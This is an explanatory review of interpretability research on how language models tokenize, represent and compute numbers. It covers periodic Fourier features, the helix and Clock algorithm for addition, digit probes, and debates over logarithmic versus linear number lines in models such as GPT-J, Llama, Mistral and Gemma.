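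These results don't show that developers should convert their existing models. *Are Non-BPE Tokenizers Ready to Improve LLM Numeracy?* compares standard BPE with three alternatives, including a method for teaching a trained model new digit groups. None of the alternatives offered a better combination of arithmetic and general language ability than BPE. Reddy and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only one of their four large models with single-digit tokens, did worst on calculations with formatted numbers. But those models differed in many other ways, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of single-digit tokens.

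### One string, several meanings

After a decimal point, splitting digits from the left makes more sense, because place value there counts from the left. For example, 0.1234 and 0.12340 are equal. Their digits after the point share a first token when split from the left (123|4 and 123|40), but share no token when split from the right (1|234 and 12|340). Trinity Large's rule applies to every run of digits, including those after a decimal point. In Hugging Face's experiment, though, the scheme that worked best for whole numbers also worked best for decimals.

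No tokenization scheme marks whether a numeral is a decimal, a version number or a date. Version 9.11 of a program is later than version 9.9, but the decimal 9.11 is smaller than 9.9. The tokens are the same in both cases, so a model can infer which order applies only from the surrounding text. Splitting digits into groups of three also works badly for dates. The date 20261205 becomes 202|612|05 when grouped from the left and 20|261|205 from the right, and neither separates the year, month and day. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) note in *TokSuite* that splitting numbers into thousands suits mathematics better than dates.

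In scientific notation, the last token can matter more than all the others. For example, 5.8e2 is 580 and 5.8e3 is 5,800, though they differ only in that token. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models that were identical apart from their tokenizers, and all of them struggled with technical notation.

Regional conventions are more dangerous. "1.200 mg" means 1.2 mg in an English text but 1,200 mg in a German one. Reddy and colleagues rewrote 336 calculations in six regional formats and asked models to answer in the same format. Accuracy was lowest when a full stop separated the thousands and a comma marked the decimals. They found that many of the full stops between groups of digits in training text come from internet addresses, which aren't used in arithmetic. Two worked examples improved performance by 20 to 60 per cent, so the models could evidently do much of the arithmetic once they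 had seen the convention.

### How much tokenization explains

Ni calls byte-pair encoding the most significant barrier to representing a numeral's value. This is plausible for frequency-based tokenizers, which may make 12345 one token and 12346 two. It is less convincing for tokenizers that split numerals by a fixed rule, because models with different rules form similar internal representations of numbers. Yuchi and colleagues could read the size of numbers from Mistral-7B, which receives numerals as single digits. Cacioli found that the distances between number representations in Llama-3-8B, which receives digits in groups of three, depend on the ratios between the numbers.

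*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in the embeddings of GPT-2, Llama 3 and even GloVe, an older method that gives each word one vector. Counts of how often each number occurs in text have the same patterns, so part of the similarity comes from the text rather than from skill at arithmetic. When the researchers trained models on addition alone, the models reliably formed a usable code for numbers only if the tokenizer split the numbers into several tokens.

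Models with the same scheme can also perform very differently. *Tokenization and the Arithmetic Cliff* compares two small models that both read single digits. Qwen2.5-0.5B got 90 per cent of three-digit problems right, while SmolLM2-1.7B, which is three times as large, got none right. The paper attributes the gap almost entirely to training. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* that a model of fixed size can add whole numbers of any length exactly, with any fixed number of digits per token, if its internal calculations are precise enough. Their proof assumes that digits are grouped from the right, and it doesn't guarantee that training will produce such a model.

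The evidence that the tokenizer causes errors is strongest when the errors change with the token boundaries, as GPT-3.5's wrong fourth digit did. Misaligned sums still occur in GPT-5, so the problem has not entirely disappeared in larger and newer models. Other errors would remain however numerals were split. A model writes the leading digits of a sum first, although a carry from the far right can change them. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) traces some wrong digits to models that look only one digit ahead for such a carry.

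## Digits on circles and addition by rotation

The patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in the embeddings of GPT-2, Llama 3 and GloVe are signs of a periodic code, a representation that repeats at a fixed interval. For example, the hour hand of a clock points the same way at 3 a.m. and 3 p.m., so it shows the remainder after dividing the hours since midnight by 12, but not whether it is a.m. or p.m.

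To place whole numbers on a circle with period T, give each number n the angle

360° × n / T

With a period of 10, each step of 1 is a turn of 36°. Counting to 37 goes round the circle three times and stops at 252°, the same place as 7 and 107, so the angle gives only the last digit. With a period of 2, even numbers land at 0° and odd ones at 180°. With a period of 100, each step is 3.6° and 37 lands at 133.2°. A model can store an angle as its cosine and sine, which are the horizontal and vertical positions of the point on the circle. Researchers call these two values Fourier features.

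The period-100 circle gives every number from 0 to 99 its own angle, but hidden states are noisy, and an error of 2° on this circle turns 62 into 61 or 63. On the period-10 circle, a model can still read the last digit correctly with any error below 18°. Suppose a model reads both circles 5° too high for the number 62. The period-100 circle gives 63.4, while the period-10 circle still gives a last digit of 2. The nearest number to 63.4 that ends in 2 is 62. With both circles, a model can tolerate errors ten times as large as with the period-100 circle alone.

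### Rough size and exact remainders

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found this division of labour in GPT-2 XL, an open model from 2019 with 48 layers. They trained it further on sums of two numbers up to 260, until it got 99.7 per cent of new sums right. They then converted the hidden state after each layer into a provisional answer. Between layers 20 and 30, this answer was seldom exact but often within 10 of the right one. For 15 + 93 = 108, the feed-forward part of layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers, and layer 45 favoured numbers ending in 8.

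To test whether the model relied on these waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered out either the waves with long periods or those with short periods (about 10 or less) from the layers' outputs. The table gives the percentage of sums the model then got right.

| Periods removed | From feed-forward layers | From attention | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 35.9 | 99.1 | 5.9 |
| Short | 98.1 | 78.4 | 27.1 |

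The errors are consistent with long periods giving the approximate size of the answer and short ones giving the remainder. Removing the long periods from the feed-forward layers led to answers that were off by 10, 50 or 100 but usually had the right last digit. Removing the short periods from attention led to errors of less than 6.

GPT-2 XL had learned the useful part of this code from ordinary text, before any training on sums. When the researchers trained the smaller GPT-2 on the sums from scratch, it reached 54 per cent accuracy. When they gave it the pretrained model's embeddings and started all its other weights at random, it reached 100 per cent in all five runs.

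They also looked at the errors of commercial models, whose hidden states they couldn't inspect. All the errors GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made on these sums were multiples of 10, as were 87 per cent of those made by Google's PaLM 2. This is weaker evidence, since a model that added digit by digit without circles could make the same mistakes.

### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark combined four circles with a straight line in a formula for the hidden state h at the position of a number a:

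h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

The brackets hold nine values. The first is the number itself, and each pair after it is a point on a circle with period 2, 5, 10 or 100 (2π is a full turn in radians). C is a table of weights, fitted separately for each layer, that maps the nine values to the 4,096 entries of GPT-J's hidden state. With a single circle, the points would form a helix, because adding 1 to the number always turns the point by the same angle and raises it by the same height. With four circles sharing one line, the shape needs more than three dimensions, but the researchers still call it a helix.

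They chose periods 2, 5 and 10 because these stood out in GPT-J's hidden states for the numbers 0 to 360. They added period 100 partly because it was also strong and partly because people write numbers in base 10. The straight line fits numbers from 0 to 99 well and then jumps at 100. It also spaces numbers evenly, whereas Cacioli found that distances in Llama-3-8B depend on the ratio between numbers.

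To check whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark repeated their swap test, inserting the helix's reconstruction of the saved hidden state instead of the state itself. The table shows how much each insertion raised GPT-J's score for the intended answer at the best layer. The last column gives the result for a strong comparison, a reconstruction from the nine directions in which the hidden states vary most.

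| Task | Saved hidden state | Helix | Nine main directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86 per cent of the effect of the whole hidden state. Leaving out the straight line reduces the score only from 7.21 to 6.83, so most of the effect comes from the circles. A helix fitted to the same numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the formula is unlikely to be flexible enough to fit anything.

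The helix does worse than the nine main directions on division, multiplication and the equation, so the hidden states must contain something else that helps with these tasks. On the equation, the helix recovers only about two thirds of the effect, even though the answer is a and the model just has to copy it.

### Adding 37 and 25

Adding two numbers on a circle means turning by the first angle and then by the second. Each circle gives part of the answer to 37 + 25:

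| Period | Angle of 37 | Angle of 25 | Total, less full turns | Reads as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | an even number |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | remainder 2 |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | last digit 2 |
| 100 | 133.2° | 90° | 223.2° | 62 |

The carry from 7 + 5 needs no separate step, because the period-100 circle represents both digits at once. But the circles don't represent the hundreds in sums above 99. On all four, 80 + 45 lands in the same place as 25, so the missing hundred has to come from elsewhere, such as the straight line.

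Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds in this way. They call the procedure the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier research on very small models trained to add remainders. Its four steps follow the route through GPT-J's layers traced earlier, now in terms of helices:

1. The model represents each number as a helix at that number's own position in the text.
2. Attention heads copy both helices to the last position.
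3. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix of the sum.
4. Layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into scores for the possible answers.

The swap tests support the first step. To test the copying, the researchers sorted the 20 most influential attention heads by what each head wrote. Eleven mostly passed on the helices of the two numbers, five passed the helix of the sum to the output, and four did both. Restricting the heads to these roles preserved almost 80 per cent of their combined effect.

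The evidence for a helix of the sum comes from the last position, where a reconstruction from the nine values for a + b sometimes worked better than one from the 27 main directions of the hidden states. GPT-J needed only about 1 per cent of its neurons, the units inside a feed-forward layer, to complete 80 per cent of the sums. The inputs to these neurons rose and fell with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They mainly followed the two numbers separately before layer 19, and the sum from layer 19 on.

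What Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find was the calculation that turns two helices into one. They suspect that it uses the standard formulas for adding angles:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

On the period-10 circle, 37 has a cosine of −0.309 and a sine of −0.951, and 25 has −1 and 0. The formulas give 0.309 and 0.951 for their sum, which is the point at 72°. Some small models add by a different method, which researchers named the Pizza algorithm. The helix of the sum had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-J, perhaps because Llama's feed-forward layers have a different design.

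### The neurons that turn the circles

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) came closer to finding the missing calculation. It traced most of the addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in the feed-forward part of layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons there. Switching off these 28 reduced accuracy on sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the others there reduced it only to 86 per cent. Most of the new errors in the second case were on sums of two large numbers, so the search may have missed some neurons with long periods.

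The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron pushes the hidden state in a fixed direction on its group's circle, with a strength that depends on the numbers being added. For 18 + 4, the pushes on each circle add up to an arrow pointing to 22. Two of the neurons record only whether the sum is odd or even. Switching off just those two moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours, as one would expect if short periods sharpen a rough estimate.

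Each neuron in Llama's feed-forward layers multiplies two readings of the hidden state, and the formulas for adding angles also require products. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, roughly 17 of the 28 neurons take one reading from each of the two amounts being added. But in plain sums, every neuron mixes both numbers in both readings, so the match with the formulas is only partial.

To work out what comes six months after August, Llama uses its decimal machinery to add 6 and 8, gets 14, and then converts 14 to February. It does this even though its hidden states arrange the months on a circle of twelve, where it could find the answer by rotation. Feucht and colleagues showed this by moving part of the hidden state from a question about months into an ordinary sum, after which the model wrote the predicted number in more than 60 per cent of cases. That figure includes answers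 exactly 100 too large, such as 114, an error that circles with a period of 100 or less can't rule out. Even when Llama named the wrong month, the transferred state often contained the right sum.

These neurons don't account for all the model's behaviour. To steer answers by changing only the circles, the researchers had to insert values ten times their normal size, which suggests that later layers also use other information.

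*Modular Arithmetic* describes addition in terms of digit positions, with separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds. In one test, the researchers ran Llama 3 8B on 347 + 231 = 578 but gave the units group the activity it had shown for 261 + 512 = 773. If that group controls only the last digit, the answer should become 573. Such swaps changed the intended digit and no other in 51 per cent of additions for units, 33 per cent for tens and 68.5 per cent for hundreds. In the much larger Llama 3 70B, the figures were 24, 15 and 33.5 per cent. None of the sums involved carrying, which would have made the digits depend on one another.

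The paper presents this as evidence against the view that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", meaning many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. It also mentions a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that found one pathway for the rough size of a sum and another for its last digit. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a neuron that responds to even sums is both a simple heuristic and part of a rotation involving the other neurons on its circle.

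### Reading and changing single digits

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024), Levy and Geva started from the observation that models' wrong answers are often far from the right answer in value but share most of its digits. When the correct sum is 833, a model is more likely to write 633 or 823 than 831. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. When it compared two numbers that differed in a single digit, it chose wrongly 6 per cent of the time if the units digit differed and 8 per cent if the hundreds digit differed. A person would find the hundreds-digit comparisons much easier because of the distance effect.

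Levy and Geva trained a separate probe for each digit of a number to map the model's hidden state to one of ten points on a circle. On numbers up to 2,000 held out from the probes' training, the probes got every digit right 91 per cent of the time for Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent for Mistral 7B. Probes for most other bases seldom got above 20 per cent, and a probe that placed the whole number on a single large circle was right less than 1 per cent of the time. The two models split numbers into tokens differently, so the tokenizer can't be what makes the digits readable.

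A circle for the tens digit is nearly the same as the helix's period-100 circle. The tens digit of 37 is 3, which is at 108° on a circle of ten digits, while 37 is at 133.2° on the period-100 circle. The gap is 3.6° for each unit in the last digit, so it never exceeds 32.4°. A probe for the tens digit may therefore be reading the period-100 circle.

To test whether the model uses these circles, Levy and Geva gave Llama problems such as "375 + 0 =" and flipped one digit to the opposite side of its circle at layer 3. Flipping the 7 should turn it into a 2 and change the answer to 325. The model wrote the intended number in 15 per cent of cases when they flipped the hundreds digit, 10 per cent for the tens and 15 per cent for the units. About half of the answers were close, typically with the changed digit off by one. Inserting a random number would produce the intended number 0.1 per cent of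 the time, so the circles clearly influence the answer. But the probes read numbers far more reliably than the researchers could change them. Levy and Geva suggest that the model also stores numbers in other forms, or that some information had moved to other positions before layer 3.

### Periodic patterns without readable remainders

Fu and colleagues showed that peaks at certain periods are not enough to establish that a model's embeddings contain a periodic code. Researchers usually detect such a code by measuring how strongly the embeddings repeat at each period and looking for peaks. But even raw counts of numbers in text have such peaks, because people write round numbers more often and round numbers come at regular intervals.

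Their theorem shows that a periodic pattern in the embeddings is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to recover a number's remainder after division by T, which for T = 10 is its last digit. If the embeddings have no strength at all at period T or at the shorter periods that divide it evenly, the average embedding is the same for every remainder, and no linear probe can tell the remainders apart better than by guessing. But for any strength, however large, there are embeddings with a pattern at least that strong on which every linear probe does almost no better than chance.

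The proof of the second part uses a simple construction. Write each number as a last digit r and a count m of complete tens, and give it the one-value embedding

e = A × r + B × m

The strength of the pattern at period 10 depends only on A. With A = 1 and B = 0.001, 37 becomes 7.003 and 97 becomes 7.009, so numbers with the same last digit sit close together and a probe can separate them easily from the rest. With A = 1 and B = 10, every number stays the same. The pattern is just as strong, but numbers ending in 7 are scattered among the others, so a probe that divides the line into ten stretches can't pick them out.

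Fu and colleagues then trained models of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. They compared a Transformer, the attention-based design described so far, with an LSTM, an older design that reads text in order and updates a memory as it goes. The table gives the accuracy of probes on the embeddings, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Source of the embeddings | Peaks at 2, 5 and 10 | Odd or even | Last digit |
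|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design | Yes | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | Yes | Chance | Chance |
| Frequency of each number in the text | Yes | Chance | Chance |

The LSTM had a stronger peak at period 10 than the Transformer, but numbers with the same last digit varied so much in other ways that the groups overlapped. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to a running sum as in a Transformer, made the remainders readable in the LSTM too.

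The researchers also altered the text to see where readable remainders come from. When they swapped numbers between passages, so that the numbers no longer matched the words around them, the Transformer's score for last digits fell from 85 to 29. When they kept the words but let the model see only one number at a time, it fell to 45. When they replaced every number with a random one drawn at the usual frequencies, it fell to chance. The peaks remained after every change. A model thus seems to learn the remainders from how numbers occur alongside words and other numbers, while the peaks need only the frequencies.

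These results weaken any claim that rests on peaks alone, but they don't undermine the filtering experiments of Zhou and colleagues or the swaps in GPT-J, because those interventions changed the models' answers.

### How widely models share the code

Number embeddings that can be decoded are very similar across models. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, applied a probe built from waves to the embeddings of numbers from 0 to 999. In almost every Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 model tested, the probe identified numbers it had not been trained on with near-perfect accuracy. Earlier studies had concluded that the embeddings were imprecise, but the imprecision came largely from their linear probes.

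OLMo 2 32B was the exception. Its embeddings showed little sign of waves and the probe did poorly on them, but the model got only 0.05 per cent of additions and 0.37 per cent of subtractions wrong. Accurate arithmetic evidently doesn't require wave-like embeddings, though this model might still represent numbers periodically in its later layers.

In a follow-up, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues call the code "almost perfectly universal". They compared the embeddings of eight models from the same three families and found that all of them shared the same 63 strongest frequencies. They chose 63 because it was the largest count that gave perfect agreement, so the exact figure means little, but embeddings of other pieces of text agreed far less. Probes of the hidden states identified numbers in ordinary sentences with more than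 80 per cent accuracy at nearly all layers, and a probe trained on one middle layer usually worked on the others. The researchers lacked the hardware to test models above 30 billion parameters, so their survey excludes OLMo 2 32B, the one known exception.

Štefánik and colleagues also tested whether the code affects answers. When a model got a multiplication or division wrong, they pushed its hidden states towards the wave pattern for the right result. At the best layers, this corrected up to 30 per cent of multiplication errors and 42 per cent of division errors. The result is evidence about how the models work, but the method can't be used to repair them because it requires knowing the right answer in advance.

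In *Beyond the Readout* (October 2026), Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues found a much smaller role for the circles in a newer model, Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google that accepts text and images. They searched its hidden states at layer 43 of 48 for a small set of directions that control the answer to a sum or subtraction. Copying the values along 22 of the 3,840 directions from one problem into another changed the whole answer to match the first problem's in 69 to 86 per cent of cases.

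They then measured how much of this control came from directions aligned with the circles. The 11 best-aligned directions recovered 23 per cent of the effect in Gemma, compared with 84 per cent for the 11 best in Llama 3.1 8B. The other 11 in Gemma recovered only about 7 per cent, so most of the effect depended on the two sets together. Writing a new number onto the circles made it the model's top answer in 52 per cent of attempts in Llama but only about 5 per cent in Gemma, close to chance. Visible circles do form in Gemma, at around layer 35, but Juan and colleagues conclude that they reflect the number code and are not how the model controls its answer.

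This is consistent with the similarity of the embeddings, because models can share a pattern at the input and compute with it differently. It also means that the Clock algorithm, for which the best evidence comes from GPT-J and Llama, may not describe newer models. We can't tell from this comparison why Gemma and Llama differ. Gemma is larger, handles images and writes numbers one digit at a time, whereas Llama writes each whole number up to 999 as one token, and any of these differences could matter.

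### The next digit, held in reserve

Juan and colleagues also tested whether Gemma represents 52 in the same way when it comes from 17 + 35 in text and from 91 − 39 in a picture. The directions that controlled answers in text recovered only part of the effect in images, and vice versa, with an average of 53 per cent for the same operation. Rotating and rescaling one set of directions to match the other raised this to 91 per cent. The layout of the numbers is therefore almost the same in text and images, but its orientation in the hidden state differs, and the distances between numbers are about a third smaller for images.

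This shared layout could just reflect the digit the model is about to write, since 52 begins with a 5 however the model arrives at it. To check, the researchers split the 22 directions into nine that the output layer can use to choose among the ten digits and 13 that have no direct effect on that choice. After alignment between text and images or between addition and subtraction, the values on these 13 directions still identified the exact result among 20 candidates in 75.5 per cent of cases, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. But changing these values alone almost never changed the whole answer.

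The 13 hidden directions hold information that the model uses later. In the key test, the researchers combined the nine output directions from a problem whose answer was 52 with the 13 hidden ones from a problem whose answer was 57. Both answers begin with 5, and Gemma still wrote 5 first, but it then usually wrote 7. Across many such pairs, the hidden directions determined the second digit in 77.6 per cent of cases. When the first digits also differed, as in 52 and 67, the model wrote the mixture, 57, about half the time.

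While Gemma computes its second token, attention retrieves the stored second digit from the position where the researchers made the change, and the digit appears in the output directions from layer 45 onwards. Gemma has therefore computed both digits before it writes either, which fits the finding that the hidden states contain much of a numerical answer before the first digit appears.

The same tests gave similar results in Mistral's Ministral 3 14B. All the answers were below 100, so the model never had to hold back more than one digit. Longer answers also involve longer chains of carries. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) links these chains to many of the wrong digits that Qwen3-4B writes when it adds three ten-digit numbers.

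## The approximate sense of size inside the model

Circles record a number's digits or remainders, and even a circle with period 100 puts 40 and 4,040 at the same point. To tell them apart, a model also needs a magnitude code, a representation ordered by size in which nearby quantities have similar vectors. Researchers have found such codes in many models but disagree about the spacing, largely because their methods differ. Some report a compressed line like the one psychologists propose for people, others report a linear encoding, and probes for single digits show no line.

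### How the method shapes the line

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, gave six open models short texts equating numbers with themselves, such as "17=17, 1004=1004, 95=95, 102=", and read the hidden state at the last equals sign. They then used principal component analysis, which does not use the numbers' values, to find the direction along which the hidden states varied most. A number's position along that direction is its place on the line.

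To measure the spacing, they took numbers close to each power of ten and fitted a factor β, the ratio of each step's length along the line to the length of the step before it. On an evenly spaced line, the step from 100 to 1,000 is ten times as long as the step from 10 to 100, so β is 10. On a logarithmic line the steps are equal, so β is 1. A value below 1 means even stronger compression. In the table, "order" is the rank correlation between the numbers and their positions on the main direction.

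| Model | Order | β on the main direction | β on a direction fitted to the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.93 | 1.33 | 1.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 2.00 |

The last column comes from partial least squares, which uses the numbers' values to find a direction that follows them. The largest numbers dominate the fit, so the resulting direction tends to stretch the upper end. The same models then look much less compressed, and Mistral-7B even appears to space larger numbers farther apart than smaller ones, though that estimate is very uncertain (plus or minus 8).

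The result for the main direction may partly reflect the length of the numbers rather than their size. Numbers near different powers of ten differ in length, and a direction that depended only on the number of digits would also have equal steps and a β of 1. AlQuabeh and colleagues therefore repeated the test with random strings of letters. The main direction captured less of the variation for letters (16 to 24 per cent) than for numbers (31 to 60 per cent), so length probably does not fully explain the result. But in Pythia and Mistral it still ordered the letter strings by length with a correlation of 0.89, and in Llama-3.1-8B it ordered letter strings better than numbers.

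The best-known evidence on the other side is *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024). They gave LLaMA-2 and Mistral-7B addition problems with numbers of two to ten digits and trained linear probes, which multiply each entry of the hidden state by a weight and add up the results. They trained every probe to predict the base-2 logarithm of the number, because the raw values covered too wide a range. The linear relationship they found is therefore between the hidden state and the logarithm, which is consistent with a logarithmic line as well as the evenly spaced one the title suggests. Cacioli writes that their probes worked best with linear rather than logarithmic targets, but Zhu, Dai and Sui didn't compare the two. The supposed contradiction arises largely because "linear" can describe either the spacing of the numbers or the type of probe.

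Even if a probe recovered the raw value, that would not show that the model spaces numbers evenly. Suppose a hidden state had only two entries, log(n) and n/100. Between 1 and 100 the first entry varies by 4.6 and the second by about 1, so the distances between numbers mostly follow the logarithm. A linear probe can still read n exactly by ignoring the first entry and multiplying the second by 100. Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously (Student Abstract)*, found something similar in embeddings from major providers. Linear models reconstructed the numbers well (R² of at least 0.95), yet the principal components explained less than 40 per cent of the variation.

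Zhu and colleagues' probes estimated rough size well but exact values poorly. At every layer, fewer than half of their readings were within 1 per cent of the right number. In the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B, the readings fell into bands by number of digits, and by layer 10 they were close to the true values.

Their interventions in Mistral-7B also show that a probe can read a size from the hidden state that the model doesn't use. At the "7" in 5678, a probe can read the value so far, 567. But when they replaced the hidden state there with one from 9999, the answer to 5678 + 1234 changed from 6912 to 6932, as if only the 7 had become a 9, so the model was evidently using the digit. Pushing the state at the end of the question towards larger values at layers 14 to 19 did produce a larger answer in 73 per cent of cases, although the change could be crude. The answer to 2936 + 3519, for example,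 went from 6455 to 12515.

Levy and Geva's probes place each digit on a circle, where 9 is next to 0, so they could not have found a number line of any spacing. Their success doesn't show whether the same hidden states also record overall size. Probes trained only on numerals identified the words "zero" to "fifty" with up to 68.6 per cent accuracy in Llama 3 8B, so the digit code is not just a copy of the written digits.

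Even the apparent behaviour of single neurons depends on how researchers look for them. Number neurons in animal brains typically have a bell-shaped response that peaks at one number. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, looked for such neurons in 17 open models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. When they ranked neurons by how well a straight line fitted their activity, they found only neurons whose activity rose or fell steadily with the number, because a neuron that peaks in the middle of the range can't score well on that test. When they allowed curved fits, they found bell-shaped neurons in every model, usually hundreds or thousands. These were common among the 30 best number neurons in Llama, Phi and Mistral, but rare or absent among the 30 best in Qwen.

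### Ratios everywhere, competence in places

In March 2026 Cacioli tried to settle the dispute with methods used to study human perception, and registered the predictions before collecting the data. The two main models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Besides the 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, the materials included 19 durations from one second to one year and 14 distances from one metre to 1,000 kilometres, each in five sentences. Two models, three kinds of quantity and the upper 16 layers of each model gave 96 combinations.

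In all 96 comparisons, ratios predicted the distances between hidden states better than differences did, with rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.96. Cacioli also fitted a curve in which the position of a number n is n raised to some power. A power of 1 means even spacing, and a power close to 0 means logarithmic spacing. The best fit for numbers was about 0.01 in both models. Qwen-2.5-7B, which Cacioli added later, had the same spacing but weaker correlations.

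This regular geometry did not guarantee good comparisons. When comparing amounts written in different forms, at ratios from 1.05 to 3.00, Llama got 78.5 per cent right. Its estimated Weber fraction was 0.20, within the human range of about 0.10 to 0.25, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.04 to 0.36, so Llama could be much more or much less precise than a person. Mistral got 74.8 per cent right, with an estimated Weber fraction of 0.53, and its accuracy depended more on the difference between the amounts than on their ratio.

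Llama's Weber fraction was in the human range, but its errors didn't follow the pattern expected of a person. If a person can tell two quantities apart 75 per cent of the time at a ratio of 1.2, the logarithmic account predicts about 57 per cent correct at 1.05 and almost no errors at 3.00. Llama scored 75.2 and 89.2 per cent at those ratios. Cacioli adjusted the Weber fraction for the model's preference for one answer position, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but Llama's accuracy rose much less with the ratio than it would if the errors came from a fuzzy sense of size. Llama got more than a tenth of comparisons wrong even when one amount was three times the other, which suggests a different problem, perhaps in working out what the expressions mean.

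Mistral's estimate is even harder to interpret. On plain numerals, such as 47 and 83, the model scored 50 per cent because it kept choosing the same answer position. Cacioli concludes that Mistral has the geometry but cannot use it for comparisons. But in the intervention part of the same study, both models got more than 97 per cent of numeral comparisons right, so the failure may have come from the wording or layout of the question.

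Both models performed at chance on durations and distances, scoring 47 to 50 per cent. Cacioli calls this the study's most informative result because the geometry was as strong as it was for numbers. But the questions mixed units, such as "1 year" and "200 days", so the models had to convert units as well as judge size. The hidden states for equal amounts in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes, were less alike than those for different amounts in the same unit. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) similarly describes models' comparisons in terms of separate rules for the number and the unit.

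Cacioli's registered plan was to repeat the test with all durations in seconds and all distances in metres if this check failed. It failed, but Cacioli did not run the repeat, reasoning that performance was at chance "regardless of format". The study had tried only one format, so its results can't show this. The mixed units could also explain part of the geometry. Seconds, minutes, hours and days are already in order of size, so if a model merely grouped durations by unit, with neighbouring units close together, the distances between its representations would look roughly logarithmic.

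As described earlier, pushing Llama's hidden state along a direction for size had a clear effect at layer 5 but hardly any at layer 23, where the geometry is strongest. In Mistral, the effect fell similarly, from 1.1 percentage points at layer 13 to 0.1 at layer 22. In both models, the effect grew steadily with stronger pushes at the earlier layer but stayed negligible at the later one. The paper gives Llama's effect at layer 23 as 0.1 percentage points in one place and 1.1 in another, so its size is uncertain.

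The study's choice of numbers also meant that it could hardly have detected a circle with period 10, even if that circle strongly influenced the hidden states. Of the 17 numbers above 9, all except the number 15 are multiples of ten, which fall at the same point on the circle. Cacioli planned to look for periodic patterns only if the smooth curves fitted badly, which they didn't, and reports no evidence of a periodic code, but given the numbers tested, this isn't evidence against one.

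*NumerosityVLM* (2026) found stronger support for a logarithmic scale in some models than in others. It examined the language components of models that also process images, using numbers from 1 to 100. In the models that were better at counting objects, a logarithmic curve explained 95 per cent of the variation in position along the main direction, compared with 73 per cent for a straight line. In the other models, the figures were 43 and 34 per cent and varied widely from model to model.

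### A jump at 100

A smooth line also doesn't describe what happens where numbers gain a digit. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), Cacioli tested whether the hidden states for 9 and 10, or for 99 and 100, are further apart than the numbers' sizes would predict. The test covered numbers from 4 to 20 and from 70 to 130 in six models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters.

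Cacioli compared the logarithmic account with a version that adds an extra distance of 1 between any pair on opposite sides of the boundary. The version with this jump fitted better at every layer analysed in every model. The improvement in rank correlation was small at 10 (0.02 to 0.09) but larger at 100 (0.16 to 0.48). At 150, where no digit is added, it was at most 0.04. There was also no jump for temperatures at about 22°C, although that is the boundary between the words "cold" and "hot".

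Between 70 and 130, the natural logarithms of two numbers never differ by more than 0.62. Adding 1 to the distance between numbers on opposite sides of 100 therefore places every such pair further apart than any pair on the same side. This crude rule fitted Llama-3-8B-Instruct much better than the smooth logarithmic scale did, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.44 at the best layer. For Mistral the figures were 0.32 and 0.14. Given the smooth scale's poor fit here, the earlier correlations of up to 0.96 are weaker evidence for it than they seem, because any code that separates small, medium and large numbers will agree well with ratios over the range from 1 to 1,000. A logarithmic line describes these models poorly for numbers within a factor of two of each other, where many practical comparisons lie.

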